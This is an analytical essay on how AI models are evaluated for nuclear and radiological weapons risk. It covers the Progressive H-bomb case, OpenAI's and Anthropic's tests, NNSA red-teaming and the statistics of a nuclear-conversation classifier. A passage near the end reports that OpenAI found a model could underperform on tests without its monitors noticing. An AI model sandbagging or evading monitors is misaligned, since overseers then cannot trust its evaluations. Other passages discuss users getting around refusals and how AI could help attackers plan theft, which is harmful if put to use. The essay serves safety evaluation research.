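Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months in 1978 and 1979 researching an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political monthly based in Wisconsin. He read, interviewed officials and visited weapons plants. The magazine's editors wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

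In February 1979, the magazine asked the Department of Energy to verify the article's technical accuracy. Morland had written it without a clearance, but his editors needed people with clearances to tell them whether it was right. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren set out the government's case in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The government accepted that some of the information was public, but said the article had a core that nobody had published before, and that the danger lay in combining certain concepts. It supported this with a sworn statement from Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe said the concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes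 knew them.

Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster and "by-pass blind alleys". Saving time in this way is a form of uplift. Warren also found that public sources suggested several possible designs without correctly describing the one used in American weapons. On this view, Morland had picked the right answer from several competing ones, as a dangerous model might.

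Physicists on the magazine's side said that the material could be inferred from public sources. Their affidavits are hard to assess, partly because the government had some sealed. According to the magazine's own selection of excerpts, *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), much of an affidavit by Ray Kidder of Livermore went into the court's secret file, as did one by Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory. Five university physicists signed affidavits although none could legally read Morland's article. The Justice Department had refused to clear three of them before the March hearing, and the other two refused clearance on principle. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Warren later wrote an opinion that the defendants could not read.

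A physicist who had not read Morland's article could describe what was in the textbooks but could not compare the two. Kidder had the opposite problem, because he had once been responsible for designing such weapons, and hints in public sources look much clearer to someone who already knows the answer. Nobody ran the obvious test of giving some able physicists the public sources, without Morland's article, and seeing what they came up with.

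### What the Argonne physicists could and could not tell

The most useful account comes from four physicists at Argonne, which is not a weapons laboratory. None of them had classified knowledge of how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine had sent them a draft before the government intervened, and *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes their reaction.

The people who reviewed Morland's draft could see from basic physics that it contained serious errors. Some of its ideas were new to them but plausible, and they thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. However, they could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a working weapon, or what else such a weapon would need. The draft also contained none of the quantities a builder would have to get right.

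The physicists learned more from the government's public affidavits, which described Morland's account as essentially correct, though incomplete. In a letter to Senator John Glenn, they complained that neither they nor anyone else could have deduced this from public information, and that the government had itself breached security. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but newspapers published it anyway.

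DeVolpi and colleagues probably overstated their case when they claimed that Morland's material had essentially no potential value to another country without official verification. A government with its own physicists could treat an unverified article as a lead and spend a few months checking it, which might be quicker than starting from nothing. But DeVolpi and colleagues were right that verification is valuable in itself, because a country that knows an approach works can stop spending money on the alternatives.

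### How the case ended

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy, and the first one it classified would win. The contest was a way to get cleared experts' opinions on the designs, but a decision to classify a design does not show that it would work.

Hansen then put together his own design without having seen Morland's and described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The department classified the letter, but a Wisconsin newspaper printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case, and the appeals court vacated the injunction without deciding whether it had been lawful. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

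To grant the preliminary injunction, a provisional order, Warren had to find that the government was reasonably likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without it. He also had to weigh the public interest and the possible harm to each side. No court made a final ruling on whether the article would have done harm, whether its contents were already public, or whether the born-secret reading is constitutional. The case therefore doesn't prove that a hydrogen bomb can be worked out in a library, or that it can't.

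It is also uncertain how free of secrets these two designs were. Officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and the reports had sat for several years on open shelves in the Los Alamos library, where a reader could have found them. Warren ruled in June that this error had not put the reports in the public domain, and he refused to lift the injunction.

Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported in the Washington Post that some Department of Energy officials suspected that sympathetic laboratory scientists had helped the writers. The Justice Department investigated and announced a year later that it would prosecute no one. Two of the Argonne physicists, who had received clearances during the case, looked for the alleged similarities between Hansen's letter and the government's secret briefs and found no significant ones. They were not neutral,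 though, because they believed they were among the suspects.

Even if nobody leaked information to Morland, he had interviewed officials and toured weapons plants, and he could have learned something from the officials' reactions. The Livermore designers had no such opportunity if the experiment's rules worked. Of the three cases, the Nth Country Experiment is therefore by far the best test of what people can do with public sources alone.

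### Producing a design and checking one

The Livermore evidence makes it fairly likely that a small group of very good physicists could produce a workable fission design without secret documents, though it would be stronger if the evaluation were public. Phillips's paper adds little, because nobody outside government can say how sound it was. The Morland and Hansen cases show that determined amateurs could put together an outline of a hydrogen bomb that officials thought worth suppressing, but such an outline is much less than a design.

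The cases offer much less support for the idea that people without secret knowledge can check a design. The Argonne physicists found errors but could not confirm the rest, which fits the earlier point that rejecting a design is easier than confirming one. At Livermore, the designers vouched for their own work, and the critics who doubted the yield used programs the designers lacked. Phillips's paper never received a public technical verdict.

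None of these people was a novice in the sense that matters for AI testing. The Livermore designers had doctorates and Phillips was studying physics. Morland comes closest, but he had six months, a magazine's backing and access to officials. The sample is also biased towards success, since a student who tried and gave up would not have made the news. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary person would do without a model.

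Past designs by people without clearance are more useful for judging how much a model could help experts. A sceptic of cleared assessment can point out that if three physicists at Livermore could design a weapon in about three person-years, a model cannot save a similar team more than three person-years of design work. An uncleared assessor can work out that limit without grading any of the model's answers. The actual saving is probably smaller, because today's physicists have better computers and more to read than the Livermore team did.

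This limit applies only to people as good as the Livermore designers. A model could enable someone to succeed who would never have finished alone. The limit also doesn't account for confidence in the design. A model that could reliably confirm that a design was sound would give a team confidence that the Livermore designers apparently lacked even after all their work.

Disagreement among experts also supports the sceptic's case. Bethe and Kidder both had inside knowledge of nuclear weapons, but they supported opposite sides in the *Progressive* case. Warren said that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could hold diametrically opposite opinions on the issues. Much of the dispute was about what an outsider could have worked out from public sources, which secret design records don't show. An AI developer that hires a cleared expert may learn reliably whether a model's answer is accurate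 but still not know how much uplift it provides.

A defender of cleared assessment can reply that the Argonne physicists could not judge accuracy, despite their expertise in nuclear technology. An uncleared specialist reading a strong model's answer on weapon design would be in much the same position. If the Livermore designers were overconfident after three person-years on a single design, a specialist who spends a week on a hundred answers should expect to do worse.

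The argument that assessors need classified knowledge is stronger when they are judging accuracy, at least if an answer has no obvious mistakes. American and Soviet designers gained their confidence by adjusting their equations to the results of thousands of nuclear tests. Better computers may have reduced the need for such data since the 1960s, but Wellerstein doubted in 2012 that anyone could simulate a specific weapon from first principles.

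## Assessing a model with unclassified information

Assessors without classified weapons knowledge often can't confirm that a weapon design is sound, but they can learn a good deal about a model. Specialists can write multiple-choice questions, hold long conversations with the model and rate how worrying those conversations are, or give volunteers a planning task with and without the model, as the Amazon study did. A developer or a university can do all of this with published material.

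Whoever writes a multiple-choice question must also supply its answer, so a writer working from open sources will leave out any question those sources can't settle. In the invented example of 100 answers, the marker could not settle 40. If the same person wrote a multiple-choice test, they could mark every answer, but the gap would then be in the choice of questions, where someone who reads only the final score wouldn't notice it.

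Developers have a large advantage over universities because they can test a version of the model without refusal training. A poor answer from that version reflects what the model can do. A university that tests a commercial chatbot usually gets the public version, and a low score may only mean that the model declined to answer. Universities can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Universities also have a legal reason to avoid detailed design tasks, since on the born-secret reading a good enough answer could be Restricted Data.

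### OpenAI's tests from o1 to deep research

In 2024, OpenAI tested o1 on two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla. It used both sets again in early 2025 to test o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep Research System Card* describe the sets and compare the newer models with o1.

The larger set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, chosen for their relevance to the spread of nuclear weapons. They cover subjects such as radiation detection, reactor physics, enrichment, the theft of material and some weapons physics. The smaller set has 87 harder questions that require extra calculations, links between fields, and tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn on the job and seldom write down.

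OpenAI ran a third test on o3-mini. Ten nuclear and radiological specialists, who had passed a 20-question quiz on OpenAI's risk levels, talked freely with a version of the model that had no refusal training. They looked for ways it could help someone make a weapon, and rated each conversation.

| Test | Size and format | o3-mini | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert conversations | 123 free-form conversations | 61 low risk, 54 medium, 8 high at first | Not among the reported tests |
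| General nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions | About the same as o1 | 3% above o1 |
| Expert nuclear and radiological knowledge | 87 multiple-choice questions | About 10% below o1 | 74%, the highest score |

Both cards repeat o1's caveat about classified information. OpenAI believed that neither system could "meaningfully assist" in developing radiological or nuclear weapons, but called this assessment "limited by what we can test".

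For o3-mini, this conclusion applies only to the version with safeguards. The specialists had rated 44% of their conversations with the version without safeguards as medium risk. When OpenAI gave the version with safeguards the prompts that had led to high ratings, it mostly refused to answer. The conclusion therefore depends partly on refusals and offers little reassurance about users who get around them.

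The handling of the eight high ratings is also questionable. Further experts reviewed those conversations and lowered every rating to medium or low. Second opinions are sensible, but OpenAI describes no similar review of the 61 conversations first rated low. Reviewing only the alarming results can correct false alarms but cannot find dangers that the first specialist missed. This matters particularly here because a specialist without weapons data may dismiss a correct answer as a mistake.

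### What a score of 74% can tell a reader

Deep research scored 74% on the harder questions, but that is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. OpenAI gave human scores for a test of tacit knowledge about biological threats, on which the experts' consensus answers scored 80% and an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Neither card gives a human score for the nuclear questions, so a reader can't tell whether 74% is typical of an experienced specialist or of a good student with a search engine. OpenAI could have found out without any secret data by giving the questions to a few specialists and a few students.

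Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses. If each question had four options, a model that knew 65% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 74%.

The mix of subjects is a bigger problem. OpenAI says the 87 questions cover nine topics, but it lists ten. Only enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices are close to the core of Restricted Data. The other topics include radiation exposure, devices that disperse radioactive material, sabotage, evading radiation detectors, and getting hold of medical or industrial sources. If the questions were spread evenly, about 17 would deal with enrichment or improvised devices. A model that scores 74% gets about 23 questions wrong, so it could have missed all 17 or none. Publishing a score for each topic would have shown how many it missed without compromising secrecy.

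Chance matters too with so few questions. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{87}} \approx 0.047$$

Treating the questions as a random sample of all the similar ones Hecla could have written gives a 95% range of about nine percentage points either side of 74%. Deep research led o1 by about seven of the 222 questions in the larger set, or 3%, which could easily be luck.

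Finally, OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Deep research got the highest mark on the harder set, yet OpenAI's conclusion about it is almost word for word the one for o3-mini, which had done worse than o1. OpenAI also reasoned that fissile material and the plants that produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. A higher test score changes none of that, so the conclusion depends mostly on these physical obstacles and rather little on the test scores.

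### Nuclear risk in OpenAI's later frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI measures a list of Tracked Categories for each major release, and each category has High and Critical thresholds that trigger specified safeguards. The revised list contains biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a new list of Research Categories, which have no such thresholds. In these areas, it promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

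To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the model to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant abilities.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate or beyond remedy.

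OpenAI doesn't specify which criterion nuclear risk fails, but its explanation mostly suggests the one about measurement. It argues that basic information about weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because of the resources required and the legal controls. It adds that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, which is relevant to whether the route to harm is plausible.

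This reasoning is awkward because a risk that is hard to measure now gets measured less regularly, even though OpenAI doesn't claim that the harm would be any smaller. Uncertainty about nuclear weapons led to a research programme, but OpenAI added extra safeguards for biology while it was still uncertain about the risk. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classed the model's reasoning version as High for biological and chemical risk, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

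OpenAI can reasonably argue that a threshold its own staff can't test would be an empty promise. The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and checks that they do, which it can do without knowing how good the answers would have been. If research did reveal a dangerous nuclear ability, OpenAI says it might strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". The weakness is that nobody outside the company can tell what finding would prompt it to act.

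OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union, again names nuclear and radiological threats. It groups them with chemical and biological threats in one category of systemic risk. But the middle of its three tiers applies only to help with "known biological or chemical threats", and the examples in the top tier are also biological. The framework repeats that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified. A company can therefore list nuclear risk, as regulators expect, without clearly defining how much nuclear help from a model would be too much.

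Since then, OpenAI's attention has moved further towards cybersecurity. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a list of the most important safety findings about the company's strongest public model. These findings concern cyber attacks, misuse, and whether the model stays within its instructions. Nuclear risk is not on the list. The fixed jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into giving harmful help, cover biological, violent and cyber requests. The list indicates where OpenAI thinks the danger lies, though it isn't a full account of testing.

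The arrangement may not last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds the document first described. The rewrite would be a good time to split the nuclear and radiological category in two, since secrecy makes only one half hard to measure.

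### Other developers and public benchmarks

Anthropic relies on NNSA for much of its nuclear testing. xAI did not evaluate Grok 4's nuclear or radiological abilities at all, according to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It cited the strength of existing measures against the spread of such weapons and judged that its models generally posed a low risk of enabling malicious use. It did not cite secrecy as a reason. The same card reports that Grok 4's biology abilities significantly exceeded those of human experts.

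xAI's argument is a version of the argument from material, and it has some force. If guards and inspectors keep weapons-usable material out of reach, good design advice is not much use. But a low estimate of risk that rests entirely on those controls assumes that the model won't help anyone get past them, and xAI did not test that. The argument is also a poor fit for radiological devices, whose ingredients are in ordinary civilian use.

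Public benchmarks don't fill the gap. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI describes as covering biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with none on nuclear weapons. OpenAI keeps Hecla's question sets private, so researchers outside the companies must write their own nuclear questions or do without.

Keeping the questions private is probably right, even setting aside the risk that they would show attackers what to read. When OpenAI let deep research browse the web during hacking exercises that were already public, the model found hints and complete solutions online. Its success rate on the professional exercises, counting one attempt at each, was 29.6%, but fell to 17.7% once OpenAI removed the attempts that had used such material. Published answers or hints would presumably inflate scores on a public nuclear test too. A university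 could instead publish its method and scores and let other researchers see the questions on request.

### Theft and sabotage instead of weapon design

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal to test for help with theft and sabotage came out of workshops it ran in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation. The workshops, held online and in person, were about whether AI could give malicious people help they could not get elsewhere.

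The Forum's reason is that lack of material holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge. For the group in the earlier calculation, perfect design help could add at most 0.0008 to the chance of success. Help with theft could add much more. A model that raised the group's chance of getting material from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and did nothing for design, would raise its overall chance of success from 0.0002 to 0.002. That is an increase of 0.0018, more than twice the most that design help could add.

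The numbers are invented, and real guards may be much harder to get past than the example suggests. The calculation also shows why assessors can't ignore design. If the group's chance of getting material rises to one in 100, perfect design help adds 0.008, ten times as much as before. A finding that design help hardly matters therefore holds only while the material stays secure.

The workshops identified three abilities that might help an attacker. A model could combine scattered public documents to find a facility's weak points, including some that no single document reveals. It could plan and refine an attack, perhaps by simulating scenarios. It could also write convincing false messages to deceive staff or to find an insider willing to help. The Frontier Model Forum calls these findings preliminary and notes that none of the abilities is specific to nuclear sites; they would be just as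 useful against a dam or a power grid.

All three depend on finding and combining information, and the civilian nuclear industry has published a lot of it. Openness about safety reassures the public, but it carries more risk now that a model can go through thousands of pages in an afternoon than it did when someone had to request and read each document.

An assessor should test whole plans as well as separate steps, because small improvements at each step multiply. Nuclear sites rely on "defence in depth", a series of independent barriers, so an attacker who beats one still faces the others. Suppose an attacker must get past four barriers and has a 10% chance at each. The chance of passing all four is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. A model that raises each chance to 15% looks only mildly helpful at any single barrier, but it raises the overall chance about fivefold, to $0.15^4$, or about one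 in 2,000. The same help with only one barrier would raise the overall chance by half.

A university could write a set of fictional public documents about an invented facility, hide a few weaknesses that can be found only by combining several documents, and count how many the model finds. Students with a search tool could try the same task for comparison. The testers would know the right answers because they planted the weaknesses, so this test avoids the problem of missing reference answers.

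An invented site may still not resemble a real one. Testers who can't see the sensitive or classified details of real sites may plant weaknesses that no operator would leave, or omit those that worry operators most. They would then learn how well the model combines documents, but not how much danger that ability poses to a real plant.

Operators and their regulators know how a civilian site is guarded, however, so a tester doesn't need a weapons designer to judge whether a scenario is realistic. A security manager could say that a fictional site is too easy without explaining how a real one differs. In January 2026, the Forum still listed designing shared tests that use no sensitive or classified information as future work.

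The Forum suggests at one point that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites than on testing AI models. Its members are AI developers, so this conclusion suits them. It still has merit, because stronger site security protects against attackers whichever model they use, including models whose developers don't test them. But plant operators can't prepare for what models can do unless somebody measures it, and developers are best placed to do that.

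### Radiological devices

Weapon design secrets have almost no bearing on whether a radiological device would work. The relevant science is radiation protection, which hospitals, universities and reactor operators use every day. A health physicist can check a model's radiation dose estimate against published tables and standard formulas. A specialist without a security clearance can therefore grade most answers on the subject, confirming correct ones as well as rejecting wrong ones.

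The protected information is mainly about particular sites. In the United States, Part 37 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires holders of large radioactive sources to control who can reach them and to limit who can read their security plans. Governments may also withhold studies of particular targets and intelligence about groups that want radiological devices. These gaps affect the choice of scenario, as they do for theft and sabotage, but assessors can still check the science.

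The Amazon study is the best evidence that unclassified tests work for radiological risks, because it found radiological uplift without using classified weapons information. The case for cleared assessors is therefore much weaker for radiological devices than for weapon design.

The argument from physical obstacles is also weaker for radiological devices. OpenAI cited such obstacles as limiting the risk from deep research, but its examples were fissile material, enrichment and reprocessing, none of which a radiological device needs. Radioactive sources for medicine and industry are far more widespread than plutonium. Knowledge may therefore be a larger part of the difficulty, so help from a model could matter more.

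Yet radiological devices have tended to be overlooked. OpenAI removed both radiological devices and nuclear weapons from its tracked list, and it gave priority to research on nuclear weapons because it expects nuclear harm to be much more severe. xAI did not test for either. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about theft covers only material for a nuclear device, not hospital sources that could be used in a radiological one.

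Severity is a fair reason to put nuclear weapons first. A radiological device would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion and do most of its damage through contamination, so it might not meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Contamination of a city centre could plausibly exceed that. By this standard, developers have good reason to test for radiological uplift, and secrecy is not a valid excuse for skipping those tests.

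### What an unclassified result can support

A test is most valuable when it rules out a danger. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's tests of o1-preview, says a test can do this if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. People without a security clearance can conclude that a model is very unlikely to guide someone through a weapon design if it can't answer textbook questions about nuclear physics.

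Testing with unclassified information worked well for weak models but is much less informative now. Deep research was already getting about three-quarters of Hecla's harder questions right in early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. A model that passes an easy test may or may not be able to do the hard task. OpenAI makes the same point in its framework, saying that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but that passing them doesn't establish it.

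Even a clear failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test elicited its best performance. OpenAI describes its test results as likely lower bounds, because better prompts or tools might draw out more. Yet it used them to support the claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist", which is about the most the model could do and so needs an upper bound. This is less of a problem when a model fails by a wide margin. If it still scores close to guessing after skilled people have spent weeks trying to improve it, a new prompt probably won't enable it to design a weapon.

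An assessor who relies on a low score should check that the model was trying, because the newest models may be able to underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade the monitors in those experiments, so the finding is not evidence that Astra hid any nuclear knowledge.

Unclassified tests are better suited to early warning. If scores on hard, unpublished questions rise sharply, or specialists start rating conversations as high risk, a developer has good reason to ask cleared experts to investigate. Some false alarms are acceptable, because checking one takes only a few days of an expert's time. But the questions must be hard enough that scores can still rise. On the 222-question set, every model except the older GPT-4o scored about the same, so that set can no longer give much warning.

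The same questions can also be used to compare models' nuclear knowledge, since results in other fields can be misleading. Specialists preferred o3-mini's biology answers to o1's, but o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1 on the harder nuclear questions. A developer that judged nuclear ability from biology results would have wrongly ranked o3-mini above o1. The comparison is fair only if the models have the same tools. Deep research could search the web when it scored 74%, so its lead may come as much from what it found online as from what it already knew.

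A ranking of models on public questions may not hold for classified ones. Two models with equal scores could differ on the choices that decide whether a weapon works, and an uncleared assessor couldn't detect the difference. For a strong model, such an assessor can report that it knows the open literature well, whether it helps people plan a theft, and whether it gives uplift for a radiological device. But the assessor can't call the model safe on the grounds that its weapon design advice is wrong at the steps that matter, because the assessor can't establish that it is.

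## Assessing a model inside the US government

Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA is the only well-documented case of people with access to nuclear weapons secrets testing a commercial AI model for nuclear risk. This testing should avoid the main weakness of unclassified tests, because NNSA's specialists can check a model's answers about weapon design against classified records. But very little of what they learned is public, and since February 2026 it has been unclear whether the testing continues.

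### Claude in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with that model, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. But the company told Axios that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude since April 2024, and its post about the nuclear classifier also gives April. Most likely the two sides made their agreement in February and needed about two months to get a model onto government systems. This inference fits the release date of the first model NNSA tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024.

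NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment because prompts about weapon design, and Claude's answers, might contain classified information. If NNSA's staff had used Claude in a web browser, their prompts would have gone to a private company's servers. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025. By November 2024, NNSA had extended its work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the public had been using since Anthropic released it in June. The testing could shape later safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have been a condition of release.

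It is also unclear what NNSA was measuring. Axios says one aim was to make sure that Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information, which is partly a test of whether the model refuses. To measure uplift, the testers would need a version without refusal training, but neither Axios nor Anthropic says which version they had. The testers may also have needed help from Anthropic engineers to get the model's best performance, and those engineers may not have been able to see the questions.

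### What NNSA tells Anthropic

To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from three months earlier, contains the same paragraph almost word for word. The paragraph describes a standing arrangement, so it isn't evidence that NNSA tested either model before release.

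Guidance of this kind may be good enough to act on, because Anthropic can block a certain kind of request on the advice of NNSA's specialists without knowing their reasons. It is much less useful as evidence, because someone who received only a score could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. In the invented example of 100 answers, a model that got every decisive step right scored 70%, and a harmless model that knew only the background science could get the same score.

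Anthropic's own checks are weaker for nuclear risk as a result. The Opus 4.6 system card describes a process in which one set of teams tests the model and writes a report, a separate team criticises the report, and the chief executive and another senior official then decide which safeguards the model needs. The critics can ask to see the questions and the model's answers for biology, but they would have to trust NNSA's summary for weapon design.

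The thresholds those officials had to apply covered nuclear weapons. A model met the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A model met the higher threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

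Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of the higher threshold, and the evidence it published for this is about biology. Even on biology, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that the case for ruling out the higher threshold was less clear than it would like, partly because "information access restrictions" limited its understanding of who might build such weapons and what they would need. If Anthropic was this uncertain about biology, where it can run its own tests, it must be worse placed to judge a state's nuclear programme.

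Secrecy explains only some of this dependence. Anthropic also left radiological testing to NNSA, although it could have run an unclassified study like Amazon's.

### The 2024 memorandum and what came of it

In October 2024, six months into the red-teaming, President Biden directed the Department of Energy in a memorandum to build facilities for testing AI models for nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. Until then, this testing had depended on an agreement between one agency and one company. The memorandum would have made it a regular government function.

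It is unclear whether the memorandum's instruction still stands. A president can withdraw a predecessor's directive, and President Trump took office three months after the memorandum was issued. Axios wrote in November 2024 that nobody knew whether the testing partnerships would survive the transition. Anthropic's did, since the company still described the work as current in February 2026. But that testing began before the memorandum, so its survival isn't evidence of whether the instruction still stands.

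The most relevant system known to have been built since then is NNSA's cloud for secret and restricted data, set up with Amazon Web Services and announced in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026). A spokesperson told FedScoop that no other cloud environment had received "enterprise authorization" to process such data.

The environment in which NNSA first tested Claude may therefore not have been cleared for Restricted Data. Top Secret is a level of classification and Restricted Data is a category, and approval for one doesn't automatically include the other. Testers could still have judged Claude's answers from what they knew, but they might not have been able to put weapon design secrets into a prompt. Given the word "enterprise", it is also possible that an earlier system had a narrower approval.

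The new cloud could host the tests that the memorandum called for, but FedScoop reports that its purpose is to support the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for speeding up science with AI. When the cloud was announced, Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said the government could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years. Cycles that long are also a serious problem for an assessor, because new models come out much faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 within eight months.

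There is little public evidence that other developers have gone through the same process. OpenAI's models run on a classified network at Los Alamos, but the stated purpose is research. CAISI's agreements with five developers permit classified tests, but that is weak evidence that anyone has run one for nuclear risks.

### The nuclear classifier

After NNSA had been red-teaming Claude for about a year, the two sides began to build a filter. Anthropic's post describes how they did it:

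1. NNSA drew up its list of risk indicators, using what it had learned from red-teaming. The list was meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, which labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign.
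4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results, and NNSA checked that the labels were right.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts let NNSA protect its secrets and let Anthropic protect its customers' conversations. But NNSA supplied the indicators, the first examples and the final judgement on the labels, so the test shows how well Anthropic's classifier reproduces NNSA's opinion of what is worrying. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the published figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the classifier look better than it is.

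By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

### What 96% accuracy means when harmful conversations are rare

Anthropic published three figures from the test. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together these reveal the mix of prompts. If $h$ is the share that were harmful, then

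$$0.948h + (1 - h) = 0.962, \qquad h = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in total. If there had been exactly 300, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The classifier raised no false alarms in 81 benign conversations, but with a sample that small, the test can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of 81 is $(1-f)^{81}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is about 3.6%.

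A rate of that size would matter a great deal in real use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Suppose that people have a million such conversations with Claude and that 100 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented, since the real ones are unknown. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms would depend on $f$:

| False-positive rate | Chance of no false alarms in 81 benign prompts | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
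|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | about 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 44% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 92% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 100 | 49% |

Reviewers would go through about 380 false alarms for every real one in the top row, and about one for every real one in the bottom row. The published test result is compatible with either, so Anthropic can't use it to decide how many reviewers to hire. The headline figure of 96% accuracy doesn't help either, because a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.99% of these million conversations correctly.

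The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. To show that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, or about 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%. Anthropic could probably produce most of these prompts without NNSA's help, since ordinary questions about reactors or medical isotopes contain no secrets.

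The classifier soon produced false positives on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless in a second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together to provide more context. The company concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial prompts don't capture well.

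That conclusion also weakens the 3.6% limit, which assumes that real benign conversations resemble the 81 in the test. If users discuss topics the test left out, such as a war, the real false-alarm rate could be higher, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic didn't publish the number of false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate the rate in real use.

There is some evidence from real use that the classifier catches what it should. It flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, because the red-teamers hadn't written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they also weren't trying to get past it, whereas someone who wanted to build a weapon would have reason to make each question look like coursework.

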